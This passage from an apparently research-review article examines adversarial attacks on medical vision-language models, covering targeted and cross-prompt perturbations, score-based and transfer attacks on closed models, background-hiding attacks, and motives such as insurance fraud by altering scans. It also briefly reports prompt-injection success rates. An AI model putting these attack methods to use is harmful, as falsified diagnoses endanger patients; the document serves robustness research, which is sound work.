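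They also ran a permutation test, which randomly swaps the clean and attacked results for some images and so reverses the sign of those images' contributions to the gap. If the attack harmed both groups equally, random swaps would often produce a gap as large as the real one. Fewer than 2% of the swaps did so under either attack.

This is good evidence of a real difference for LLaVA on GQA, and it rules out differences between images as the cause, though not differences between questions. LLaVA's clean accuracy was 29 points lower on relation questions in the subset, so it probably gave many of its correct answers with lower confidence, and a small change in the image features could flip them more easily. Hard object questions might be just as fragile. A fairer test would match object and relation questions by how far the right answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer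 on the clean image.

MedGemma's smaller version, MedGemma 4B, could help separate question difficulty from spatial ability. *ReXVQA* reports that it scored 85.2% on presence questions, 85.0% on absence questions and 83.5% on location questions. Because these starting scores are close, a larger drop on location questions would be harder to attribute to difficulty. Each question type would also need to be tested without images, because a fine-tuned text-only model can answer many ReXVQA questions from their wording.

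If the gap survived those controls, it might be because answering a presence question requires only some trace of the finding in the image tokens, while answering a location question also requires the finding's position. The study doesn't test this or any other mechanism.

### The gap in defended models

Under the per-pixel attack on GQA, the three defended models, SLADE, FARE and TeCoA, had overall accuracies of 53.87%, 53.69% and 50.73%, compared with 42.78% for ordinary LLaVA. Banerjee and Saifuddin argue that a gap between object and relation questions remains. They measure this gap as the percentage of clean accuracy lost under attack on relation questions minus the percentage lost on object questions.

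For clean accuracy, however, they use the scores of *undefended* LLaVA. Their measure therefore combines the accuracy lost to the attack with any accuracy the model lost when it was trained to resist attacks. The table compares their figures with ones based on each model's own clean scores. Accuracy is in percent, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Object, clean → attacked | Relation, clean → attacked | Gap G | Normalized gap, LLaVA's clean scores | Normalized gap, own clean scores |
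|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.73 → 70.02 | 57.33 → 35.90 | 5.72 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| SLADE | 85.63 → 76.55 | 57.39 → 48.15 | 0.16 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| TeCoA | 74.55 → 73.43 | 46.46 → 45.00 | 0.34 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 78.77 → 76.92 | 50.21 → 47.82 | 0.54 | 6.3 | 2.4 |

Banerjee and Saifuddin leave ordinary LLaVA out of this comparison. Its gap, calculated the same way, is 19.1 points, so the defences reduced the gap by 62% to 72%. They reduced the gap in raw accuracy to about half a point or less. SLADE lost almost the same number of points on both groups, so its normalized gap comes mainly from dividing similar losses by different starting scores. For TeCoA and FARE, most of the reported gap comes from lower accuracy on clean images.

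Under the L2 attack, the defended models scored between 49.95% and 51.86% on GQA, below ordinary LLaVA's 53.85%. LLaVA's score overstates its robustness, because the per-pixel attack brought the model down to 42.78% with perturbations that the L2 budget also allows. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the defences made the models less robust. None of the defended models had medical training, and their clean accuracy on ReXVQA was below 39%, so their results give little guidance on how well the same defences would protect MedGemma.

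### What the comparison says about medical training

On ReXVQA, the per-pixel attack lowered Gemma-4's accuracy by 59 points and MedGemma's by only 12. MedGemma kept 86% of its clean accuracy, compared with 27% for the fine-tuned models in Pramana and colleagues' experiment. MedGemma was not made by training Gemma-4 on medical data, so these results don't establish that medical training protected it.

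Google built MedGemma-1 on Gemma 3 (*MedGemma 1 model card*). The Gemma-4 model in the study has a different, larger vision encoder with 550 million parameters. Its language model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. Since the attack works on the encoder, the change of encoder alone could explain much of the contrast. The pixel scale may matter too. On the −1 to 1 scale that MedGemma's software uses, a budget of 4/255 lets the attack change each pixel by at most two brightness levels. Banerjee and Saifuddin don't state which scale they used.

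The right comparison for MedGemma 27B is Gemma 3 27B, which the study didn't attack. On clean images, medical training raised the word-overlap score on SLAKE from 42.5 to 70.3 and accuracy on Google's internal test of retinal photographs from 20.3% to 75.3%. The training also changed the vision encoder, so running the same feature attack on both models would show directly whether training on medical images made the encoder easier or harder to disturb.

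According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the 27B multimodal version was also trained to locate anatomy on chest X-rays, using an extra dataset called Chest ImaGenome. MedGemma still lost more accuracy on location and geometry questions than on presence and absence questions. Without results for Gemma 3, the effect of the extra training on that gap is unknown. However, LLaVA's larger gap on GQA shows that a model can have this weakness without medical fine-tuning.

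Gemma-4 now has a closer medical counterpart. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026, and that its larger version is built on Gemma 4 and also has 3.8 billion active parameters. An experimenter could attack this version on the same ReXVQA questions as Gemma-4. If the two models have identical vision encoders, the same perturbed images could be used on both, and any difference in the damage would come from the parts that medical training changed.

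## Attacks aimed at one question and attacks that work for any question

The attack on MedGemma did not use the question and only disturbed the vision encoder's features. An attacker who knows the question in advance can choose which wrong answer the model gives. But someone who tampers with an X-ray in a hospital archive probably doesn't know what a doctor will later ask about it, so the perturbation has to work for many questions.

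### A chosen wrong answer for each question

The X-ray that a model labelled an MRI came from a test by Chang and colleagues, with 900 questions about MRI, CT and X-ray images. For each question, they picked one wrong answer and used white-box PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to push the model towards it. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the right answers and the wrong answers the attack was aiming for.

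| Imaging type | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacker's answer | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 96.3 | 41.7 | 54.3 | 4.0 |
| CT | 72.7 | 32.7 | 59.0 | 8.3 |
| X-ray | 70.0 | 16.7 | 76.3 | 7.0 |

Under attack, the model gave either the correct answer or the attacker's chosen answer to between 92% and 96% of questions. The attacker's choice made up 93% of the errors on MRI, 88% on CT and 92% on X-rays. If the model could no longer use the image and was guessing among four options, that share would be only about a third. The attack therefore steered the model toward the chosen answer. The X-ray accuracy of 16.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, also supports this conclusion.

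The attack also redirected answers that were already wrong. The percentages are consistent with 300 questions per imaging type, which means the model got 82 CT questions wrong on clean images. Under attack, only 25 of its CT answers were neither right nor the attacker's choice.

But success rates of 54% to 76% are modest for a white-box attack. Thota and colleagues' targeted attack on the pathology model PLIP succeeded every time. Chang and colleagues don't report how many steps their attack used, and they tried only one wrong answer per question, so the model's worst-case accuracy is probably lower than these figures suggest.

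### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Chang and colleagues don't name the model they attacked, but they took their questions from *MedVLM-R1*, in which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested their own model on 300 MRI, 300 CT and 300 X-ray questions. The clean scores make it fairly easy to guess which model Chang and colleagues attacked.

| Model | MRI | CT | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that Chang and colleagues attacked | 96.3 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
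| MedVLM-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 95.3 | 70.3 | 69.0 |
| Same base model, supervised fine-tuning | 94.0 | 54.3 | 34.0 |
| Base model, Qwen2-VL-2B, untuned | 61.7 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 30.3 | 26.0 |

MedVLM-R1 differs from the attacked model by three questions on MRI, seven on CT and three on X-rays. None of the other models Pan and colleagues tested comes close on all three, so the attacked model was very probably MedVLM-R1.

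Pan and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a general-purpose model with 2 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO for about four hours on 600 MRI questions. The reward gave one point for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, and up to one more for the correct letter. This fine-tuning included no CT scans or X-rays, although Qwen2-VL's original training may have included some. So the attack results compare one imaging type the model was fine-tuned on with two it wasn't.

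The attack did the least damage on MRI, where it should have done the most if fine-tuning on a type of image made the model fragile on that type. It removed 77% of the model's above-chance accuracy on MRI, 94% on CT and 121% on X-rays, where the model ended up worse than guessing. This fits poorly with the collapse that Pramana and colleagues reported, in which the fine-tuned models did badly on the benchmark they had trained on.

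This is still weak evidence that familiarity with a type of image protects a model. CT and X-rays were both missing from the fine-tuning, yet their accuracies under attack differ by 16 points, while MRI and CT differ by only 9, with a margin of error of nearly 8. Something other than familiarity must explain the difference between CT and X-rays, and it could be the difficulty of the questions or how strongly the model favored the right answer before the attack. A model that gets 96% right on clean images probably favors the right answer strongly on most of them, and a weak attack may not be enough to change its answer.

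The main missing experiment is the same attack on untuned Qwen2-VL-2B. If its MRI accuracy under attack were below 41.7%, the fine-tuning would have helped, at least against this attack. The supervised version would also be worth attacking, since it scored about as well as MedVLM-R1 on MRI but 19 points below the untuned model on X-rays. The models are small and the test has only 900 questions, so the experiment would take little compute.

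MedVLM-R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may have made the attack harder to aim. Pan and colleagues found that some of this reasoning was empty (the model wrote that it would analyse the image, then gave a letter) and some pointed to a different answer from the one the model chose, so the written reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard.

### One perturbation for many questions

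A perturbation that makes a model answer "MRI" to "What type of image is this?" may do nothing when someone asks whether the heart is enlarged. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) sought a single altered image that would make a general-purpose VLM produce the same output, usually the word "unknown", whatever the prompt. They found that perturbations computed with one prompt rarely worked with others.

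The obvious remedy is to compute the perturbation on several prompts at once, by minimizing the sum of the losses:

L(x + δ, q₁, T) + L(x + δ, q₂, T) + … + L(x + δ, qₖ, T)

where q₁ to qₖ are the prompts and T is the target text. This helped, but most of the gain came from the first few prompts, and beyond about ten there was little more to be had. A list of prompts covers only a few points in the space of possible wordings, and the perturbation can fit those points without covering what lies between them.

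Luo and colleagues' Cross-Prompt Attack, or CroPA, therefore adds an opponent. Alongside the image perturbation δ, it learns a perturbation τ of the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model:

min over δ, max over τ: L(x + δ, q + τ, T)

Suppose the altered image already makes "unknown" very likely for one prompt, with a loss of 0.1. A step on τ shifts the prompt's embeddings to raise the loss, perhaps to 2. The next steps on δ change the image so that "unknown" becomes likely for the shifted prompt as well. The shifted embeddings needn't correspond to any real words, because the attacker uses them only to optimize the image against a harder prompt and then discards them.

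In the untargeted version, the image perturbation raises the loss on the model's original answer and the prompt perturbation lowers it, so the game becomes max-min.

CroPA beat the plain multi-prompt attack on all three models that Luo and colleagues tested. They used a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times the limit in Chang and colleagues' experiment. In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results. They also found that the attack took more than six hours on a large graphics processor for 50 images and was very sensitive to the random starting perturbation.

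### SPARTA: the same game on medical models

Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) brought this idea to medical VQA in *SPARTA*. Their attack uses a max-min game between the image perturbation and a learnable text context, a set of input vectors that the attack adjusts as it runs. Hanif (2025) explains the motive in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work. A single perturbation could corrupt a medical model's answers to many different prompts.

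SPARTA also computes the perturbation in the frequency domain. An image can be written as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. A frequency-domain attack converts the image's pixels into those weights, changes the weights and converts the result back into pixels.

*Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023), also part of Hanif's thesis work, shows one way to do this in an earlier attack on models that outline organs in 3D scans. The attack divides each weight by an entry in a table, rounds down and multiplies by the same entry, much as JPEG compression does. A table entry of 10 turns a weight of 37 into 30. An entry of 40 turns it into 0, which removes that wave pattern from the image. The attack learns the table that does the most damage, with a cap on its entries.

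Converting an image to frequencies loses no information, so every change to the frequency weights is also a change to the pixels. With the same per-pixel budget, a frequency-domain attack can't produce any perturbation that ordinary PGD couldn't, but it might find more effective ones than PGD does, because adjusting one weight shifts a whole pattern across the image. If the attack caps the table entries instead of the pixel changes, it has a different budget, and a fair comparison with a pixel attack has to match how much the images change.

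Across three medical VLMs and four medical VQA datasets, SPARTA's average attack success rate was 67%, compared with 62% for the baseline. This means about one-eighth fewer attacks failed, a real but modest improvement if it holds up.

Whether the five-point average gain holds up depends partly on how it is spread across models and datasets. Three models and four datasets make up to 12 combinations, so the gain could be five points in each, or 20 points in three of them and nothing in the rest. Sample size also matters, because with 1,000 independent attacks per method, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points. The result may also depend on the random start, and Mittal and colleagues' finding about CroPA suggests that a gain of this size needs repeated runs before anyone credits it to the method.

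Success rates also depend on how success is defined. Luo and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the output differs from the output on the clean image. This includes harmless rewordings and changes from a wrong answer to the right one. A rate of 67% on that definition would therefore overstate the medical harm, and it is not comparable with the 54% to 76% in Chang and colleagues' experiment, where only one particular wrong answer counted as a success.

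The baseline's 62% success rate is arguably the more important number. If a simpler attack succeeds that often across different questions, not knowing the question is only a modest obstacle for the attacker, whichever method is better. It would also be useful to compare SPARTA with an attack on the vision encoder alone, like the one on MedGemma, using the same budget. If that attack did as well, the learned text context would be adding little.

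An attack that works for any question gives the attacker less control over the answers. A doctor would soon find it odd if the model gave the same answer to every question, such as the "unknown" that CroPA forces. The attack would be more convincing if the model said "MRI" when asked about the type of image and "brain" when asked about the organ, so that its answers agreed. An attacker could try this by pushing the image's encoder features towards those of a different image. Mittal and colleagues do something similar to choose CroPA's starting perturbation, using a picture generated to match the target text, and report that it raises the success rate.

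### When the text already contains the answer

So far, the text input has contained only the question. In a hospital, an image often comes with a written report, and Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* that combining images with text makes a model more robust.

They trained classifiers to label chest X-ray examinations as normal or abnormal, using 3,999 examinations from Indiana University, each with a frontal image, a side image and a report. One network processed the images and a medical language model processed the text. Early fusion joined the features from both and passed them to a final layer. Late fusion trained an image classifier and a text classifier separately, then trained a small layer to weigh their outputs. The ensemble simply added the two outputs.

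The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of one class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The "attacked part alone" is the image classifier for image attacks and the text classifier for text attacks. PGD took 10 steps.

| Attack | Attacked part alone | Early fusion | Late fusion | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
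| FGSM, 8/255 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 84.5 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| PGD, 0.2 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 83.5 | 4.0 |
| Synonyms in the report | 37.3 | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| Half the words deleted | 81.1 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| PGD, 8/255, and synonyms | | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

Under PGD at 8/255, the image classifier's score fell to zero while late fusion stayed above 92. Mozhegova and colleagues take results like this as support for their hypothesis that multiple inputs add robustness. But the text they supplied included the "findings" and "impression" sections of the report, where a radiologist describes what the X-ray shows. One of their examples reads "No acute cardiopulmonary disease", from which a classifier could predict the label with little help from the X-ray.

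The rest of the table fits that explanation. When the attack replaced words in the report with synonyms, late fusion scored 33.0, below the text classifier alone, so the untouched X-rays gave no protection. The ensemble, which always weights the image and text classifiers equally, collapsed under PGD at 8/255 despite having the same two inputs. Late fusion seems to have resisted that attack because its final layer learned to rely mostly on the text.

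The image attacks may also have been weaker than they appear. At a budget of 0.2, late fusion scored 83.5 under PGD but 79.1 under FGSM, although a working PGD attack should do more damage than the one-step FGSM. When the team reused perturbations between late fusion and the ensemble at that budget, one of the two fell to an F1 of 0, lower than either had scored under direct attack. Late fusion's 83.5 is therefore a poor estimate of its worst-case performance.

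F1 is also an awkward measure here because about 64% of the examinations are abnormal. If "abnormal" is the class being scored, a model that always gives that answer gets an F1 of 78, so the scores of around 80 after deleting half the words could mean that the model had little ability left. The synonym attack has a different weakness. It produced sentences such as "The lungs are authorize", which anyone reading the report would notice.

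Unlike these classifiers, a VLM answering "Where is the opacification?" has no report to rely on if an attack corrupts the image.

Giving a VLM the radiologist's report would probably protect many of its answers in the same way, but by then a radiologist has already read the image. A better test of Mozhegova and colleagues' idea would give the model only the report's "indication" section, which states the reason for the examination, such as chest pain. That text is available before anyone has read the X-ray and provides some information about the diagnosis without revealing it.

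## Attacks without access to the model's weights

A hospital may use a closed model such as GPT-5, or run its own fine-tuned model on a private server. An attacker who can't obtain the weights can't compute the gradient, so a high success rate in a white-box test doesn't show that an outsider could do the same damage. Hiding the weights doesn't make the model safe, though, because an attacker can still send it many slightly different images and estimate the gradient from its output scores, or compute a perturbation on another model and try it on the target.

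### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the model returns a probability for each answer letter. The attacker picks a random pattern u, which assigns +1 or −1 to every colour value in the image, and sends the model two versions of an X-ray, one with the pattern added and one with it subtracted. The finite-difference estimate of how fast the loss rises along that pattern is

slope = [L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / 2h

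where h is the size of the change, here one brightness level. If the correct answer "C" gets a probability of 0.78 with the pattern added and 0.82 with it subtracted, the losses are 0.248 and 0.198, and the slope is 0.025 per level. Suppose a second pattern gives probabilities of 0.81 and 0.79, for a slope of −0.0125.

To estimate the gradient, the attacker multiplies each pattern by its slope and averages the results. A pixel value with +1 in both patterns gets an estimate of about 0.006, and one with +1 in the first and −1 in the second gets 0.019. Both estimates suggest that brightening would help the attack. Using more patterns improves the estimates. The attacker can then take a step, as in PGD, and repeat the process from the new image.

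This takes many queries because each pattern tests only one direction and MedGemma's input has about 2.4 million values. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) write in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that a black-box attack on a standard image classifier usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 queries. A white-box attack could succeed with as few as 10 gradients.

They reduced the number of queries by searching only low-frequency patterns, which are broad and smooth. Their images had 150,528 colour values. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction left one sixty-fourth as many numbers to search, or 2,352. To check that harmful perturbations still existed in this smaller space, they ran a white-box Carlini-Wagner attack within it. The attack still succeeded every time, although the mean squared change to the image was 2.5 times as large. With only 147 numbers, success fell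 to 56%. In black-box attacks, the restriction cut the number of queries by a factor of two to four.

The smaller search space alone doesn't explain the gain in efficiency. If all frequencies affected the answer equally, discarding 63 of every 64 directions would discard the same share of the useful ones, and the attacker would gain nothing. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) compares attacks restricted to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, and finds that low frequencies always work best. The advantage did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) also reports more efficient black-box attacks when perturbations are instead restricted to low rank, meaning that they combine a small number of simple patterns.

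### A query attack on MedGemma

*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, applies this approach to medical VQA. Zero-order optimization uses only a function's values, not its gradient. The researchers searched over low-frequency patterns to attack MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from MedXpertQA. The attack made more than 40% of initially correct answers wrong across radiology, pathology and electrocardiography.

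That shows an attacker can mislead these models without their weights, but how fragile they look depends on the benchmark. In Banerjee and Saifuddin's test, MedGemma 27B scored only about 7 points above guessing on MedXpertQA. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, about two-thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses. When the model is guessing, its scores for the top options are probably close together, so a small perturbation could change the answer. A 40% success rate would be more alarming on a benchmark that the model answers well. Random smooth noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation would be a useful control.

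The result also contrasts with Banerjee and Saifuddin's white-box attack on the vision encoder, which reduced MedGemma 27B's correct answers on the same benchmark by a net 5%. A net loss understates the number of answers that changed, but the gap is large. A likely reason is that the query attack targeted the answer scores directly, while the encoder attack did not use them. An attacker with less access to the model may therefore do more harm if the attack has a better objective.

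Attacks that could change colours were consistently more effective than attacks limited to brightness. A brightness-only attack changes a pixel's three colour values together, so it has a third as many numbers to adjust. The brightness-only results are more realistic for X-rays and CT scans, because these images are grey and software that stores one brightness value per pixel would remove any tint the attacker added. Pathology slides and skin photographs are in colour, so an attacker can change the three values separately.

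The attack also requires next-token scores. If a product displays only the final answer, the attacker cannot measure a slope, because most small changes leave the answer unchanged. The researchers recommend monitoring the scores a system exposes, and a provider could also withhold them.

Withholding scores makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Guo and colleagues also tested the boundary attack, which needs only the model's final decision. It starts with an image the model already gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping each change only if the answer stays wrong. Using low-frequency patterns, the attack needed a median of about 1,000 queries to fool a standard classifier with an imperceptible change. They fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service with a similar number. A VLM could be harder to attack this way if it words its answers differently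 each time. The provider might also notice a user sending a thousand nearly identical versions of one X-ray.

### Borrowing gradients from another model

A transfer attack avoids those queries. Different models often learn similar image features, so a perturbation that misleads one may mislead another. The attacker downloads one or more substitute models and computes the perturbation on them with ordinary gradients. Many transfer attacks choose a target image and change the original until the substitutes' vision encoders produce similar features for both:

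maximize over δ: cos( f₁(x + δ), f₁(x_target) ) + … + cos( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target) )

where f₁ to fₘ are the substitutes' encoders. Using several encoders makes it less likely that the perturbation exploits a peculiarity of one of them.

An attack should work better the closer the substitute is to the target, which matters particularly for fine-tuned models. A hospital that fine-tunes MedGemma keeps its own weights private, but anyone can download the original. If the hospital froze the vision encoder, the attacker has an exact copy of it, and an attack on the encoder's features will disturb them just as much in the hospital's model, though the effect on the final answer remains uncertain. The transfer tests on medical models below use more distant substitutes, so they probably understate the risk to such a hospital.

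Shiroshima and Takemoto compared white-box and transfer attacks on medical images in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (2025). They used 18 cases of cancer confirmed by tissue examination, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. For the transfer attacks, their substitute models were OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP, which match images with captions, and BLIP, another image-text model. They also tested prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions to the model in the prompt or the image. The table gives attack success rates (%).

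| Model | White-box | Transfer | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not possible | 44 | 57 |
| MedGemma | over 80 | 37 | 38 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | not possible | 17 | 69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | not possible | 6 | 48 |

The MedGemma row is the most informative because it compares both kinds of access on the same model. Without the weights, the attacker's success rate fell by more than half but was still over a third.

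Differences between models are much less certain with 18 cases. With one attempt per case, the 95% interval would be about 25% to 66% for GPT-5 and 1% to 26% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference between those two is probably real, but the results don't show whether GPT-5 and MedGemma differ. A rate of 37% is impossible with one attempt per case, so Shiroshima and Takemoto probably made several. Repeated attempts on the same images add less information than new cases would.

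They suggest that medical training makes a model more resistant to prompt injection, since MedGemma had the lowest rate. But the results don't include Gemma 3, the general model behind MedGemma, and MedGemma had the second-highest rate under transfer attacks.

### Newer models and stronger attacks

All four of these models now have successors, and it isn't obvious whether the successors are safer. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports results for a transfer attack called SGA, which altered both photographs and their captions, on small OpenAI models that had to judge whether the two matched. The attack succeeded on 69% of pairs for both GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but on only 33% for the newer GPT-5 Nano and 47% for the newer GPT-5 Mini.

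Attacks have improved too. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight transfer attacks on six commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of general images for each model. Chain of Attack, an older method, succeeded 0.1% of the time, while the paper's own attack succeeded 75.0% of the time. Testing with only the older attack would have made these models look almost perfectly robust. The 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet could likewise understate its vulnerability to stronger attacks.

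Their attack matches the features of small regions as well as those of the whole image. It also averages the gradient over copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, so the perturbation depends less on how one encoder processes an image. In a smaller test, leaving out these copies lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%, while moderate JPEG compression of the attacked images lowered it only to 80.3%.

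In August 2026 the team repeated the main test on newer models, with a budget of 16/255. The attack succeeded on 81.2% of images for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 55.7% to 61.4% for three versions of GPT-5.6. The Claude model was easier to mislead than the GPT models, the reverse of Shiroshima and Takemoto's result, so neither ranking reliably shows which company's models are more robust.

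These rates depend heavily on the definition of success. Jia and colleagues had each model describe the altered image and the target image, then had GPT-4o rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, counting 0.5 or more as a success. At a threshold of 0.9, the attack proposed in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on only 3% to 15% of images, depending on the model. An attacker who wants a model to report one particular false diagnosis needs something closer to the stricter threshold, though even 0.5 may be higher than necessary if any wrong diagnosis will do.

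### Hiding the change in the background

General transfer attacks can leave visible marks on medical images, because faint patterns stand out against smooth grey areas. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya et al., ACL 2026) addresses this with MedFocusLeak, an attack that perturbs the background and leaves the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis unchanged.

A segmentation model first outlines the important region, such as a tumour. The attack then perturbs patches outside it so that the substitutes' features move towards those of a target representing a plausible but false finding. A second loss term compares the model's attention to the important region with its attention to the altered background. (Attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation inside the model.) Lowering this term shifts attention to the background, so the model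 makes less use of the evidence that would contradict the false finding.

The attention term accounts for much of the effect. Without it, the attack's average score fell from 0.74 to 0.55 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A GPT-4 judge assigns each score, from 0 to 1, by comparing the model's text for the clean and altered images. The score is high if an important diagnostic detail has changed while the type of image and the general context have stayed the same. The average is not a success rate, because 0.48 could mean that about half the attacks worked perfectly or that nearly all of them worked partly.

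Ghosh and colleagues tested 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin images, with a budget of 16/255. They used four versions of CLIP, a general image-text model, as substitutes. The table compares MedFocusLeak's average score with the highest score among five earlier attacks.

| Model | Type | Best earlier attack | MedFocusLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | General, open | 0.69 | 0.79 |
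| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General, open | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical, open | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General, closed | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | General, closed | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, open | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The two medical models have very different scores, one close to the open general models and the other below GPT-5, so the table doesn't support a simple claim that medical training makes a model more or less fragile. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low scores of MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to their reasoning. That is possible, but the models differ in many other ways, and nobody tested the same model with and without reasoning.

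The judge's rating also has no baseline. As in Luo and colleagues' tests of CroPA, it compares the model's output with its own output on the clean image, so an attack that happened to correct a mistake could score highly. Testing random noise in the same background patches would show how much of MedVLM-R1's 0.40 came from the attack.

The paper measures image similarity as the cosine between the features of the original and altered images in MedCLIP, a medical image-text model. MedFocusLeak averaged 0.85, against 0.59 to 0.83 for the earlier attacks. MedCLIP similarity is an awkward measure of visibility, since a perturbation designed to change one encoder's features may change another's without being visible to a person. The paper defines the score that combines similarity and misdirection as a geometric mean, which would be about 0.64 for GPT-5. The main results give 0.40, which is close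 to the product of the two numbers, but a later table uses the geometric mean, so the combined scores in the two tables can't be compared.

The human evaluation is a better guide to visibility. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, used scales from 1 to 5 to rate 30 cases per image type for each of three attacks.

| Attack | Harm from the altered text | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
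| MedFocusLeak | 3.94 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| M-Attack | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

For image quality, 5 meant the altered image was indistinguishable from the original, and 3 meant the changes were noticeable but the image was still readable. An average of 3.5 is closer to "noticeable", which fits poorly with the paper's description of the attack as imperceptible. But the interns compared the altered image with the original, and a doctor who sees only the altered image would be less likely to spot a problem.

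A smaller perturbation budget would make the changes harder to see but weaken the attack somewhat. At 4/255, the average score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.48 to 0.33 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack also requires an image with a background, so Ghosh and colleagues expect it to work less well on pathology slides, where tissue may fill the frame.

### Who would alter a medical image, and why

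An attacker has to change the image after the scanner produces it and before the model receives it. Hospitals usually keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which passes them to other software. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* lists an insider with PACS access among those who could corrupt a radiology model's training data. The same access might let that person alter a scan before a model receives it.

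Money is the motive researchers discuss most. *Rebirth of Distributed AI* describes insurers moving towards using models to decide on reimbursement, in a system where these decisions are worth billions of dollars. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the arguments of Finlayson and colleagues, who give a hypothetical example from eye care. Official guidelines may require coverage of a procedure once a patient meets certain criteria, so a clinic could alter an image to make the insurer's model classify the patient as meeting them. The clinic wouldn't have to break into any system, because it prepares and sends the file itself.

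Finlayson and colleagues also point to features of medicine that help an attacker. Medical images are highly standardized, so a perturbation doesn't have to work under different lighting and camera positions, as one on a road sign would. Many medical systems share the same basic architecture, which helps attacks transfer between them. In borderline cases, even experts may disagree about the right answer, which makes tampering harder to prove.

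The main objection is that an attacker without access to the weights usually has easier options. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. In a well-known scenario, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

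In medicine, too, an insider who can alter a scan in the archive may also be able to delete it or replace it with another patient's, and a dishonest clinic could send an insurer a scan from someone who does meet the criteria. If the attacker can add text, prompt injection may be enough. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that models applied to medical tasks can be vulnerable to it. In Shiroshima and Takemoto's test, prompt injection succeeded more often than transfer attacks on all four models, although the margin on MedGemma was only one point.

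The objection is weaker when people may check the image later. A radiologist could recognize a substituted scan by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones, and an auditor could spot an instruction written across it. A slightly perturbed scan still shows the right patient's anatomy, so if an insurer questions the claim, the clinic can say the model simply made an error. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can offer better deniability and stay undetected for longer. But they argue that attackers don't strictly need one, so a defence that stops only invisible changes would leave cruder methods available.

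## What fine-tuning itself does to robustness

To find out whether fine-tuning makes a model fragile, researchers need to attack the same model at different points in its training. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers and general images in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million labelled images and fine-tuned 231 versions of it, using seven methods and six datasets. Many VLMs use this type of network as a vision encoder.

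Each model was attacked during training using 15 steps of white-box PGD with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level. The attack ran every 50 training steps for the first 700 steps and less often after that.

### Accuracy under attack rises, then falls

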